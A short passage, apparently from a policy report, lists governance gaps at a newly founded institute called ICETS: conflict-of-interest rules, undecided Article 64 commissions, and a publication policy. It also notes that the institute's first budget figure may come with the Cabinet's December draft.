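- **Conflicts of interest.** ICETS needs rules for professors who might recommend funding for their own field, and for a chair who also leads a large manufacturer.
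- **Work under Article 64.** There is no date for a decision on whether ICETS will get commissions.

Some of these gaps are normal for an institute a few weeks old. The publication policy and conflict-of-interest rules are the most urgent, because ICETS should have both before its first study begins.

No further announcement about ICETS had drawn attention by early December 2026. The Cabinet usually adopts its draft budget in the second half of December, so the first figure for the institute's fiscal 2027 funding may appear then.
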